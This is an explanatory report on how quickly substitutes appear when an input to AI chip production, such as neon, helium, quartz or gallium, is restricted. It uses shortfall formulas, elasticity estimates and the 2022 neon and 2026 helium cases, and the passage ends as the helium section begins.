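# How fast substitutes appear when one input to AI chips is restricted

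## What goes into an AI chip and where supply is concentrated

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models. Turning raw silicon into a finished chip takes 1,000 to 1,500 steps, more than 50 types of specialized equipment and hundreds of materials, according to *SIA Comments Section 232 Investigation* (2025), a filing by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of US chipmakers. One country or one firm supplies most or all of the world's demand for some of those materials and machines. Since 2010, export controls, two wars and a hurricane have cut buyers off from several of them. Each time, the damage to chip production depended on how soon buyers found a way around the loss and how well it worked.

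A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that one government or firm can cut others off. A restriction is any sudden loss of access to an input, such as one caused by export controls, an embargo, a war or a natural disaster. A substitute here means anything that lets chip production continue without the restricted supply, including a second gas supplier, a less pure grade of quartz, a changed manufacturing process, or a laser that needs less gas.

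### From quartz to packaged processor

A chip begins as polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon. Wafer makers melt it in a fused-quartz bowl called a crucible and grow one large crystal, called an ingot, from the melt. They slice the ingot into wafers, thin discs 6 to 12 inches across. Because the molten silicon touches the crucible, the quartz must be extremely pure. *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a yearly summary from the US Geological Survey (Goodin, 2026), defines high-purity quartz as containing less than 100 parts per million of impurities; some ultra-high-purity products contain less than 10. *A tiny town just got slammed by Helene* (Brumfiel, Neuman and Domonoske, 2024) reports that wafer makers can often use a crucible only once. The same quartz also goes into parts of the chipmaking equipment, according to the trade publication Semiconductor Digest.

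The wafers then go to a fabrication plant, or fab, which builds the circuits in layers. For each layer, the fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. Etching removes the material that the pattern leaves exposed. Other tools clean the surface and add new films, and the cycle starts again. The yield is the share of chips on the finished wafer that work.

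Shorter wavelengths of light print finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines work at 248 or 193 nanometers (nm, billionths of a meter), and the 193 nm type prints features down to 38 nm, according to *Light and lasers*, an explainer from ASML, the Dutch company that leads the field. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines work at 13.5 nm and print finer lines in one exposure. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, according to Freebody's *In Semiconductor Manufacturing and Beyond, Extreme-Ultraviolet Extends Its Reach*. Other companies, notably Nikon and Canon in Japan, also make DUV machines.

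A DUV laser makes its light from short-lived molecules of argon and fluorine, or krypton and fluorine, but 96 to 97.5 percent of the gas in its chamber is neon, according to *Noble gases and the shock of war* (2023), an article from SPIE, the international optics society. *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors* (2022), a briefing by DeCarlo and Goodman for the US International Trade Commission, says neon acts as a buffer and carrier gas and helps keep defects low and yields high. Operators have to change the gas regularly. A neon shortage affects DUV machines but not the light source in EUV machines, which uses laser pulses to vaporize droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. The shortage still matters for the most advanced chips, because fabs that own EUV machines print many of the coarser layers with DUV.

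Chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning. An official at the South Korean supplier Wonik told Aju Daily that the liquid acid is used for wet etching and the gas for dry etching, and that the gas is much harder to make. In 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports of hydrogen fluoride and two other materials to South Korea. The Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan's wartime history* lists the others as photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, a material for smartphone displays.

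Fabs use helium for cooling and for finding leaks, according to The Oregon Group, which publishes research on critical minerals. Chipmakers are minor customers for the gas. Goodin (2026) estimates in *Helium and Rare Gases* that semiconductors, fiber optics and controlled atmospheres together accounted for 17 percent of helium use in the United States in 2025. That is less than the share for laboratories and specialty gases and about the same as the share for balloons and airships.

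The machines that make chips use rare earths, a family of 17 metallic elements. Yttrium oxide coats components of these machines, according to a summary by the market research firm TrendForce (2026) of reporting in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei.

A packaging plant cuts the finished wafer into chips and mounts them. An AI accelerator usually combines a logic chip, which does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside it that supply its data. HBM is a form of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and its wafers go through much the same steps as those for logic chips. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes makers of advanced logic and DRAM adopting the same EUV machine. A restriction at the wafer stage can therefore affect both the processor and its memory.

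Gallium and germanium have a smaller role in AI chips than their prominence in trade disputes suggests. AI processors are made of silicon, and the two elements reach AI hardware mainly through the power, radio and optical parts around the processor. Gallium nitride transistors handle high voltages with low losses, which suits them to power conversion and radar, according to *Beyond Rare Earths*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Gallium arsenide is used in laser diodes and light detectors. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) attributes 73 percent of US gallium consumption to integrated circuits and 26 percent to optoelectronic devices like these. The integrated circuits in that figure are made of gallium compounds, unlike the silicon logic of an AI accelerator. Germanium is used most in the glass of optical fiber, which carries data between machines, and next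 in infrared optics, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026). *Germanium* also records a more direct route into chips through germane gas, which some kinds of chipmaking use.

### Who supplies each input

A supplier's market share just before a restriction limits how much supply can be lost at once. In 2009, the last full year before China's dispute with Japan, Chinese mines produced 129,000 of the world's 133,000 metric tons of rare earths, according to USGS (2011). For gallium, the relevant year is 2023, when China began requiring export licenses. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) covers that year.

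| Input | Use | Leading supplier | Share before the restriction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for molten silicon; equipment parts | Two firms at Spruce Pine, North Carolina | About 95% of ultra-high-purity quartz (2024) | Semiconductor Digest |
| Neon | Laser gas in DUV lithography | Ukraine | About 50% of world neon (2022) | DeCarlo and Goodman |
| Helium | Cooling, leak detection | United States; Qatar second | US 43%, Qatar 33% of world output (2025) | Goodin |
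| Hydrogen fluoride | Etching and cleaning | Japan | About 70% of world etching gas (2019) | The Daily Star |
| Gallium | Power, radio and optical parts | China | Up to 98% of world output (2023) | USGS |
| Germanium | Optical fiber, infrared optics, some chipmaking gas | China | About 68% of world output | CSIS |
| Rare earths | Coatings on equipment parts (yttrium) | China | 97% of mine output (2009) | USGS |
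| EUV machines | Printing the finest layers | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | Freebody |

Several of these percentages are less certain than they look. Estimates of Spruce Pine's share run from 70 to 99 percent, and much of the spread probably comes from differences in what people count. The 95 percent figure is the combined share of Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, the two producers in the town, and it covers only the ultra-high-purity grade. The share should be lower if it includes all quartz under the looser limit of 100 parts per million, since Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, India and Russia also produce quartz of that kind. That category is wide, with 2024 prices ranging from $500 to $17,000 a ton. Goodin gives no world production total, so there is no official figure for Spruce Pine's share.

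SPIE puts Ukraine's share of world neon production before the 2022 invasion at 50 to 70 percent. DeCarlo and Goodman put it at about half for 2022 and say Ukraine supplied 70 percent of chipmakers' neon in 2014. Reliance on Ukraine also varied widely between buyers. Nearly all the chip-grade neon that the United States imported came from Ukraine, while ASML reportedly got only 20 percent of its neon from Russia and Ukraine together.

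Japanese firms dominated the supply of high-purity hydrogen fluoride, the grade that advanced chip lines need. Trade statistics obscure this dominance because the customs category combines all grades. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) shows that South Korea bought 63 percent of its hydrogen fluoride imports by value from China in 2018 and only 32 percent from Japan. Wccftech's *Semiconductor Raw Material Import Critical For South Korean Industry* puts Japan's share at 43.9 percent for the first five months of 2019, down from 72.2 percent in 2010.

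China's share of gallium drops to around 50 percent for refined, high-purity metal, but CSIS finds that refiners elsewhere depend almost entirely on raw gallium from China. The germanium figure is less reliable than the gallium one because most producers do not publish their output, and Tolcin calls the available estimates difficult to verify.

Helium is the one case where the country that lost its supply was not the largest producer. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium at a single industrial complex, Ras Laffan, until Iranian strikes halted production there in 2026, according to the data site Voronoi. The overall share for rare earths is a poor guide to the share for any one element. Yttrium and scandium still come almost entirely from China, according to The Financial Express' *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce* (2026).

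### Consumables and machines

Some inputs become part of the product. Silicon is in the processor, while gallium and germanium are mostly in the parts around it. Manufacturing uses up others, such as neon, helium, hydrogen fluoride and quartz crucibles. Production needs a steady supply of both kinds, and a restriction stops production when stocks run out. A fab with three months of neon in stock has three months to find a substitute if it loses all its deliveries, or six months if it loses half. After the Spruce Pine flood, Semiconductor Digest estimated that the quartz in the supply chain might last only a few months.

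Lithography machines stay in service for years, and a ban on new sales leaves the installed ones running. ASML (2026), the industry's main supplier, reported sales of €32.7 billion for 2025, of which €8.2 billion came from machines that customers already owned. That revenue comes from maintenance and upgrades, according to *Lithography systems* by the German technology site heise, and some upgrades make an existing machine print faster. ASML also sold 300 new systems and 27 used ones that year. So a country that loses access to new machines first loses growth in chipmaking capacity. Even that loss takes time to show, because more than a year passes between the delivery of a machine and the arrival in stores of chips from a new production line, according to heise.

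Installed machines protect against a sales ban only while they can be kept running. They need maintenance and spare parts, and DUV machines also need laser gas. If a government bans servicing as well as sales, the installed machines start to wear out, and the effect resembles a slow cut in the supply of a consumable. Yttrium coatings fall somewhere between equipment and consumables. The head of Great Lakes Semiconductor, a US company, told Jackson, Lampert and colleagues at Reuters that a shortage would lengthen production times, raise costs and make equipment less efficient, but that immediate shutdowns were unlikely.

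### Restrictions on everyone and restrictions on one country

Hurricane Helene shut both Spruce Pine producers on September 26, 2024 (Goodin 2025, *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*), and every crucible maker in the world lost access to their quartz. The loss of Ukrainian neon in 2022 and Qatari helium in 2026 worked the same way. In such cases, total supply shrinks, all buyers compete for what is left, and world output of AI chips is at risk. The neon figures suggest that some buyers suffer more than others, but none can make up the shortage by turning to a supplier with plenty.

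Export controls usually target one country. Japan's 2019 measure applied to South Korea, and between October 2022 and July 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Such measures change who can make advanced chips, but they don't destroy the world's capacity to make the input, and chipmakers elsewhere carry on as before, perhaps with more orders. The target can also get the same material through a third country, which a disaster would rule out.

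A government can move from restricting exports to all buyers to restricting exports to one country. China's 2023 licensing rule for gallium and germanium covered buyers everywhere, and its commerce ministry stressed that the rule did not target any particular country. In December 2024 China banned exports of both metals to the United States, including resale through third countries. Whether such a ban holds depends on how many sellers there are and how easily the goods can be resold. A few kilograms of gallium can be resold several times, but ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so a country it may not supply has no other seller.

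## How price, delay and quality loss combine into lost output

A chipmaker that loses an input may have to pay more, make fewer chips or make worse ones. Simple arithmetic can show which of these does the most damage, and how much the damage depends on how quickly substitutes appear.

### Higher prices

An input's cost share is the part of a finished product's cost that goes on that input. When the input becomes dearer, the cost of the product rises by:

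cost increase = cost share × proportional price rise

Suppose a gas makes up 0.1 percent of the cost of a finished wafer. If the gas becomes ten times as expensive, the wafer costs 0.9 percent more. The gas would have to become about 100 times as expensive to raise the wafer's cost by 10 percent. A fab would normally rather pay that than leave its machines idle, so a price spike alone rarely stops chipmaking. A physical shortage can stop it, because the fab may be unable to buy enough gas at any price.

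Price spikes hurt more at the start of the supply chain, where companies spend much of their money on raw material. *Novel indicators for the quantification of resilience in critical material supply chains* (Sprecher, Daigo and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem for neodymium, a rare earth used in magnets. The metal was usually a trivial expense for manufacturers of finished products, but smelters would have had to tie up a lot of capital to hold a reserve. The manufacturers either would not pay for a reserve or were too far removed from the smelters to arrange one. So a reserve that would protect a whole industry cheaply may never exist, because the company best placed to hold it can't afford it.

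### Delay and the shortfall formula

Sprecher and colleagues use three measures to describe how a supply chain recovers from a shortage. The time lag is the time between the restriction and the first measurable effect of a substitute. The response speed is the share of the whole market the substitute takes over per year once it has started. The maximum magnitude is the largest share of demand it can replace. The last two are shares of a market, so they can be compared across materials as different as neon and neodymium.

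At any moment, the shortfall is:

shortfall = share of supply cut off − share replaced

The share replaced stays at zero until the time lag has passed, then grows at the response speed until it fills the gap or reaches the maximum magnitude. Adding up the shortfall over time gives a total in years of normal use. A total of 0.5 equals losing the entire supply for six months.

Earthquake engineers use a similar sum for damaged infrastructure. Sprecher and colleagues considered applying it to materials but doubted that the total would mean much across very different supply chains. Their doubt is reasonable, because a total of 0.3 years could be a 10 percent cut lasting three years or a complete stop lasting almost four months, and a company might survive only one of them. The total is useful if it is reported with the timing of the losses.

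Suppose a war removes 30 percent of the world's supply of a gas. Substitutes start after six months and then replace 20 percent of the market per year. During the first six months, users are short by 30 percent, which comes to 0.15 years of normal use. The gap closes over the next 18 months, averaging 15 percent, which adds 0.225 years. The total shortfall is 0.375 years, or four and a half months, of normal use, spread over two years.

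The gas shortfall adds up to 0.375 years of normal use, or four and a half months. A stock worth three months of normal use covers all but about six weeks of it, and if every chip needs a fixed amount of gas, those six weeks are lost output. If users draw on the stock only to fill the gap, chip output stays normal for about ten and a half months, until the stock runs out. Output then drops by 22 percent and takes another 13 months to recover.

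If substitutes can eventually fill the whole gap, the total shortfall is cL + c²/(2v), where c is the share cut off, L is the lag in years and v is the response speed. Because c is squared in the second term, doubling the share cut off more than doubles the shortfall. The table shows the effect of changing one number in the example.

| Change to the example | Total shortfall, in years of normal use | Lost output with a three-month stock |
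|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.125 years (about six weeks) |
| Substitutes start after three months | 0.30 | 0.05 years (under three weeks) |
| Substitutes grow twice as fast | 0.26 | 0.01 years (under a week) |
| The restriction removes 60 percent of supply | 1.2 | 0.95 years |
| Substitutes can never replace more than 20 percent of demand | 0.35 in the first 18 months, then 0.10 every year | 0.10 years in the first 18 months, then 0.10 every year |

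If the substitutes have a maximum magnitude of 20 percent, they stop growing after 18 months and users remain 10 percent short. A larger stock would delay the loss but could not prevent it. Only a second substitute, lower demand or the end of the restriction would end the shortage.

The example also treats all users alike, but in a real shortage some can pay far more than others. Suppose chipmakers use a fifth of the gas and outbid everyone else, which they should be able to do because the gas is a small share of their costs. The 70 percent of supply that remains is more than three times what they need, so they lose no output. The other users together get 50 units of gas instead of 80. Chipmakers would run short only if the restriction removed more than 80 percent of world supply. Helium comes close to this case, since chipmakers use only a small part of it. But outbidding doesn't help when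 a government bans sales to one country's chipmakers, because sellers who obey the ban won't sell to them at any price.

Buyers can make a shortage worse by stockpiling during it. If every user in the example tried to add three months of stock during the first year, demand would rise by 25 percent just as supply fell by 30 percent. Something like this happened with rare earths in 2010. According to Sprecher and colleagues, German companies held about five weeks' stock of neodymium magnets before the crisis, and Japanese companies held several months' stock. Some Japanese companies then raised their stocks to two years' supply. The Japanese trader Santoku already held a year's supply, in the form of grinding waste, and its customers demanded that it hold two. It bought the second year's supply at peak prices and could not recover the cost when prices fell. Sprecher and colleagues conclude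 that this kind of buying turned a disruption into a crisis.

### Quality loss

A substitute can fill the whole gap and still leave the chipmaker worse off. Quality loss is the fall in output, yield or performance that remains after the substitute is in use. Its parts multiply, because the computing capacity that leaves a fab is:

capacity = wafers × chips per wafer × yield × speed of each chip

Suppose a lower-grade material reduces yield from 80 to 72 percent and the working chips run 5 percent slower. The fab then produces 90 percent as many chips at 95 percent of the speed, or 85.5 percent of the computing capacity it produced before. If it also has 10 percent fewer wafers, that falls to 77 percent. A fab with spare machines could start 11 percent more wafers to make up for the lower yield, but the chips would still be slower.

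Small defects also build up over a long manufacturing process. If a poorer input ruins an extra 0.1 percent of chips at each of 100 steps, it ruins about 9.5 percent of them in total.

Unlike a delay, a quality loss continues for as long as the substitute is in use. In the illustration, a 14.5 percent loss of capacity would take about ten months to reduce output by more than the six weeks lost to delay.

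Chipmakers may have to choose between a quick substitute and a good one. Sprecher and colleagues found that magnet buyers could switch to a lower grade of the same magnet almost instantly, while redesigning a product took much longer. One major supplier said roughly 20 percent of its customers had switched grades, and the researchers think the true extent was probably greater. They found almost no publishable data, since companies are reluctant to disclose a change that can reduce a product's performance or life. Quality loss from substitution may therefore be more common than public evidence suggests.

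### The elasticity of substitution

Users can often get by with somewhat less gas per chip than the fixed amount assumed so far, for example by recycling gas or spending more on maintenance. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily they do this when relative prices change. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of gas leads users to cut the gas they use per unit of other inputs by about 0.5 percent. With an elasticity of zero, they keep the same proportions whatever the price.

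Economists often represent this with a constant-elasticity production function. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, use it to study Germany's supply of natural gas:

Y = [α^(1/σ) × G^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, G is gas and X is everything else, such as labor and capital. The weight α reflects the importance of gas and equals its cost share at the start, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. As σ approaches zero, the function becomes:

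Y = min(G/α, X/(1−α))

In the fixed-proportions case, which economists also call Leontief production, the scarcer input limits output. If gas supply falls by 20 percent, output falls by 20 percent, and a fifth of the workers and machines sit idle. The drop is the same whether the gas accounts for 0.1 percent of costs or 10 percent, and losing the gas entirely would stop production in either case.

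Even a little flexibility changes this a great deal. Moll and colleagues set the cost share of gas at 1 percent and cut its supply by 20 percent. Output falls by only 0.2 percent at an elasticity of 1, and by 2.7 percent at an elasticity of 0.05. The cost share now matters too, and doubling it to 2 percent raises the loss from 2.7 to 4.5 percent.

A 20 percent cut is mild compared with what many chipmaking inputs could suffer, given that one country supplies half or more of several of them. Larger cuts in the same function, still with a cost share of 1 percent, have much worse results:

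| Cut in gas supply | Output loss, elasticity 0 | Output loss, elasticity 0.05 | Output loss, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 1.6% |

At an elasticity of 0.05, users can absorb a moderate cut in gas supply, but they soon run out of easy savings. After that, each further loss of gas reduces output by more than it would under fixed proportions, so the total loss approaches the fixed-proportions figure. Whether an elasticity is dangerously low therefore depends on the size of the cut.

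### Measurements of the elasticity

Elasticities are hard to measure from ordinary trade data because prices and quantities affect each other. The earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan on March 11, 2011 gave economists a rare chance to see what happens when supplies fall without warning. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) links US customs records to data on who owned each importing firm, and focuses on the US affiliates of Japanese multinationals. Inputs from Japan made up nearly 22 percent of these firms' costs, compared with 1 percent for other firms.

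The researchers had no monthly figures for each firm's US output, so they used its exports to Canada and Mexico as a stand-in. They compared the Japanese affiliates with other multinationals, weighted to match them in size and industry. The Japanese affiliates' imports and output fell at the same time and by about the same percentage, as they would if production required inputs in fixed proportions. Monthly car production figures support this result. Japanese carmakers' US output fell almost 60 percent below trend in May 2011 and was back to normal by September.

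Boehm and colleagues also estimated a production function with data from the six months before and the six months after the disaster. For the Japanese affiliates, the elasticity of substitution was 0.2 between Japanese materials and other materials, and 0.03 between materials as a whole and labor and capital. For other firms that bought from Japan, the elasticity between Japanese and other materials was 0.42 to 0.62. Economists had commonly assumed values of 1 or more.

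The low values probably reflect how specialized the parts were, since the affiliates bought most of their imports from within their own corporate group. A lithography machine is at least as specialized as a car part, but neon is the same from any supplier once it is pure enough. The disruption was also short, and a manufacturer that expects its usual parts back within months has little reason to redesign its product. The earthquake estimates therefore apply best to the early months of a restriction.

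Buyers adjust more over longer periods. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) measured how trade responded to tariffs in 183 economies and more than 5,000 product categories between 1995 and 2018. Governments sometimes change tariffs because trade has changed, so the study looked for tariff changes that trade was unlikely to have caused. Members of the World Trade Organization must generally charge one another the same "most favored nation" tariff. When a country changes that rate, the change also applies to minor exporters, who are unlikely to have influenced the decision. The study compared these exporters with others whose trade agreements exempted them from the rate.

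A tariff that added 1 percent to the cost of importing reduced the value of trade by 0.76 percent in the year after the change and by about 2 percent in the long run, which took seven to ten years to reach. Less than 40 percent of the eventual adjustment therefore happened in the first year. The long-run response ranged from 0.75 to 5 percent across 11 broad product groups.

These figures include changes such as exporters entering or leaving a market, so they are not elasticities of substitution inside a factory. A small tariff also creates much less urgency than an embargo, so chipmakers who lose a material may well adjust faster than the figures suggest. Still, the study gives good reason to expect the elasticity to rise over several years. An estimate from the first six months will overstate the damage from a long restriction, and one from the tenth year will understate the damage from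 a sudden one.

### Why a cheap input can matter more than its cost share

The cost share is a good guide to the harm from a higher price. Charles Hulten's 1978 theorem seems to make it a good guide to the harm from lost production too. Under the theorem, if an industry's productivity falls by 1 percent in an efficient economy, total output falls by 1 percent times the industry's sales as a share of GDP.

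Hulten's theorem uses an industry's sales as a share of GDP to estimate how much a disruption to that industry reduces total output, but it is exact only for very small disruptions. In a large one, the sales share changes. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017) compares Walmart with the US electricity industry. Each has sales of around 4 percent of GDP, so the theorem implies that losing the same fraction of either would do equal damage. Baqaee later explained in EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021) that electricity's share would rise sharply in a shortage because its users can't do without it, while Walmart's would probably fall as shoppers went elsewhere.

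A better approximation uses the average of the share before and after the shock. Baqaee and Farhi apply this to the oil crises of the 1970s. They estimate that world oil production fell 13 percent below its trend between 1973 and 1980. Spending on crude oil was 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972, so the simple calculation gives a loss of 0.23 percent of world output. By 1979, the share had risen to 7.6 percent. Using the average share, 4.7 percent, raises the estimated loss to 0.61 percent.

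A shortage also does more harm when workers and equipment can't move into producing the scarce input, as Baqaee and Farhi show. Many chipmaking inputs have this problem, because hiring more people will not quickly produce another deposit of high-purity quartz or another maker of EUV machines. In these cases, an input's share of costs before a restriction can badly understate the loss.

### The dispute over Russian gas

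In 2022, German economists, companies and politicians argued publicly over how low the elasticity for gas was. Germany was getting about 55 percent of its gas from Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine that February. On March 7, Bachmann, Moll, Schularick and colleagues estimated that an immediate end to Russian gas imports would reduce Germany's output by 1 to 3 percent in the first year.

Many in German industry and politics thought this was far too low. The chief executive of BASF, the world's largest chemical company, asked whether Germany wanted to "destroy our entire economy". Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that don't work. Studies for trade unions and business groups predicted losses of 6 to 12 percent. Krebs, funded by the German trade union federation, and the research firm Prognos, working for a business association, both gave the 12 percent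 figure. This account of the forecasts comes from Moll and colleagues, who were on the other side of the argument.

The critics mainly argued that shortages would cascade. Glassmakers need gas, drug companies need glass bottles and hospitals need drugs. If nobody along the chain can substitute anything, a 20 percent cut in gas becomes a 20 percent cut in everything that depends on it. Bachmann and colleagues replied that substitution is possible at many points in the chain. A company that can't make ammonia without gas can import ammonia, and customers can switch to firms that use less gas. An economy can therefore have a much higher elasticity than any factory in it, as the economist Hendrik Houthakker had shown in theory in 1955. So even if managers were right that their own plants could not do without gas, they may have been wrong about the country as a whole.

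Russia reduced gas deliveries through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. Explosions destroyed the pipeline in September. Moll and colleagues found that German gas use from July 2022 to March 2023 was about 20 percent lower than in previous years. Industry used 26 percent less and households 17 percent less. Output in sectors that use a lot of gas, such as chemicals and glass, fell by up to 20 percent, but total industrial production declined only slightly. GDP shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated.

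Germany's GDP figure can't directly confirm a forecast of a 1 to 3 percent loss, because nobody knows how much the economy would have grown with Russian gas. But it makes the highest forecasts very hard to believe, because a 12 percent loss would mean the economy had been on course to grow by about 12 percent.

Critics could reply that Germany had five extra months, from April to August, to fill its gas storage. Storage was about 65 percent full at the end of the winter, and Moll and colleagues calculate that it would still have been about 25 percent full if Russian gas had stopped in March and people had used the same amount of gas. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that the forecast held up but also credits good policy. Models of this kind assume that governments let high prices encourage people to save, and many governments have not. In his view, the cutoff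 may have been a major shock for BASF but not for the whole economy.

The German case offers chipmakers limited reassurance because their supply cut could be much deeper. Germany lost a supplier of more than half its gas, but imports from other countries replaced much of the loss, so the economy had to manage with only about 20 percent less. With a cut of that size, even a little flexibility greatly reduces the lost output. At a chokepoint, there are few other suppliers to replace what is lost.

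Chipmaking is also a single industry, so it is more like BASF than the German economy. Germany could import ammonia when it lacked the gas to make it. A country that loses access to lithography machines could likewise import finished chips, unless the same governments restrict those too, as the United States has done with sales of advanced chips to China. If a restriction hits every fab in the world, imports can't replace the lost output. Chipmakers could still use the scarce material for their most valuable products first, a flexibility that a single factory lacks. AI chips would probably be among the first products supplied, and makers of cheaper chips would bear more of the loss.

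## Stocks, saving and other suppliers: neon in 2022 and helium in 2026

New gas plants take a year or more to build, so in the first months of a shortage chipmakers have to rely on existing plants. Chipmakers can use up their stocks, outbid other users, adjust machines to need less gas, recycle used gas, or order from another supplier. The loss of Ukraine's neon in 2022 and Qatar's helium in 2026 tested these responses. Both times analysts warned that chip production might suffer, but it seems to have carried on.

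### Where neon comes from

DUV lasers consume neon because operators have to keep replacing the gas in the laser chamber. The only commercial source of neon is air, which contains 0.0018 percent neon. Air separation plants, which are built to make oxygen and nitrogen, cool and compress air until each gas turns liquid at its own boiling point. Neon comes off with the nitrogen, in a crude mixture with helium that is about half neon, and a second plant purifies it. According to *Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)* (2022), a briefing from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, capturing rare gases is profitable only at plants that make more than 1,000 metric tons of oxygen a day. Most plants of that size stand beside steelworks, which need the oxygen to turn iron into steel.

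Ukraine's large share of the market goes back to the Soviet Union, which fitted the oxygen plants at its steel mills with equipment for rare gases. Ukrainian companies later learned to purify neon to more than 99.999 percent for lasers. One of them, Ingas in Mariupol, also purified crude neon from Russian steelworks.

High neon prices won't lead steelworks to make more steel, but they can still increase the neon supply because many large air separation plants don't capture their neon. JRC calculated that 40 percent of the capacity at the EU's large oxygen-using steel plants had no link to rare gas production. Adding capture equipment takes one to three years, according to an industry estimate that the briefing cites.

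### The price spike of 2014 and 2015

Neon prices jumped after Russia occupied Crimea in 2014, but accounts of the size of the jump differ widely. DeCarlo and Goodman cite a rise of more than 600 percent. SPIE gives 60 percent, which is so far below the other estimates that it may be a slip. JRC cites an annual price in 2015 about 20 times that of 2013. Ukrainian customs data show a smaller rise, although they mix neon with krypton and xenon:

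| Year | Average value of Ukraine's rare gas exports, per cubic meter |
|---|---|
| 2013 | $52 |
| 2014 | $51 |
| 2015 | $174 |
| 2016 | $98 |
| 2017 | $67 |
| 2018 | $95 |
| 2019 | $86 |
| 2020 | $136 |
| 2021 | $228 |

The average price did not change in the year of the occupation, more than tripled the next year, and had fallen most of the way back by 2017. Long-term contracts probably explain the delay. Suppliers sell most rare gas under confidential contracts, so when the price of the small amount traded freely jumps, the increase takes time to reach the average buyer.

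In response to the shortage, laser makers adjusted their control software and began purifying used gas and feeding it back into the laser. JRC estimates that this cut the neon needed by 25 to 70 percent. Some chipmakers built up stocks or found suppliers outside Ukraine. The gas company Linde invested $250 million in a plant at La Porte, Texas, designed to produce 40 million liters a year, or about 11 percent of the world's estimated output of purified neon in 2017. China also added a good deal of capacity, and Ukraine lost about 20 percent of the world market. But US importers still relied on Ukraine eight years later.

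### The loss of Ukrainian neon in 2022

Neon was already scarce before the invasion. China had closed steel mills from September 2021 to clean the air for the Winter Olympics, which also stopped their neon production. Chinese neon prices had reportedly tripled or quadrupled by early 2022.

Ingas and its main rival, Cryoin in Odesa, had both stopped production by March 11, 2022. A third producer, ArNOX in Kyiv, told customers it could not fulfill its contracts. The fighting devastated Mariupol, where Ingas had its plant and two steelworks had supplied crude neon, so Ukraine lost both the raw gas and the means of purifying it. Chinese neon prices rose tenfold that March.

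The amount of neon lost is uncertain. SPIE reports that Ingas had been making 15,000 to 20,000 cubic meters a month and Cryoin 10,000 to 15,000, which together is 300 to 420 million liters a year. Germany's mineral resources agency, cited by JRC, put the 2017 total for the whole world at about 360 million liters of purified neon. The market had grown since then, but these figures still fit poorly with the usual estimate that Ukraine supplied half the world's neon.

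Losing half the world's neon would have been serious because chipmakers had few other users to outbid. Lithography accounted for about three quarters of neon demand, so even if chipmakers had bought all the remaining neon, they would have had only about two thirds of what they normally used. They would have had to make up the other third by using stocks, saving gas or getting more of it produced.

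Estimates of chipmakers' stocks ranged from 1 to 12 months of supply. If a company lost half its deliveries, its stock could last 2 to 24 months. Approving a new source of laser gas takes 3 to 18 months, according to DeCarlo and Goodman. In that case, a company with one month's stock might run out before it could approve a new source, while a company with a year's stock could wait for even the slowest approval. JRC expected smaller chipmakers to be more vulnerable for this reason.

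The industry may have saved less gas in 2022 than reported. SPIE lists a cut of 25 to 70 percent among the responses to the war, but other accounts give the same range for the 2015 shortage. A company that had already adjusted its lasers could not save the same gas twice. The earlier work still helped, because each laser needed less neon when the war began and existing stocks lasted longer.

Some alternative supply also existed or was planned before Russia invaded Ukraine. China had about half of the world's neon purification plants by 2018 and was already South Korea's main supplier. Companies had already planned South Korea's first plant for both crude and purified neon, which was due to open in 2022 with a capacity of 22,000 cubic meters a year, or 16 percent of the country's demand. South Korea had been getting 34 percent of its neon imports from Ukraine and Russia, and Russia restricted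 its exports of rare gases in mid-2022. The plant could replace roughly half of what South Korea stood to lose. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, announced plans to have some of its neon made in Taiwan.

In spring 2022, JRC warned that the disruption might be severe and that a shortage could spread through the electronics industry once stocks ran out. A year after the invasion, SPIE described higher costs and more complicated purchasing, but no idle fabs. Intel and the equipment maker Applied Materials expected supplies to stay tight well into 2023. Prices had not yet returned to normal, and it is hard to say when they did because suppliers don't publish them. The evidence that chip output held up is therefore mostly the lack of reported stoppages, which does not rule out a small loss of output or a slowdown at a small chipmaker.

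### Qatar's helium stops

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026. On March 2, after Iranian drone attacks, Qatar's state gas company halted production at Ras Laffan, where it separates helium from natural gas. *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan 2026) reports that two days later the company declared force majeure, a legal notice that events beyond its control prevented it from supplying customers. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Within days, the world had lost about 30 percent of its helium supply.

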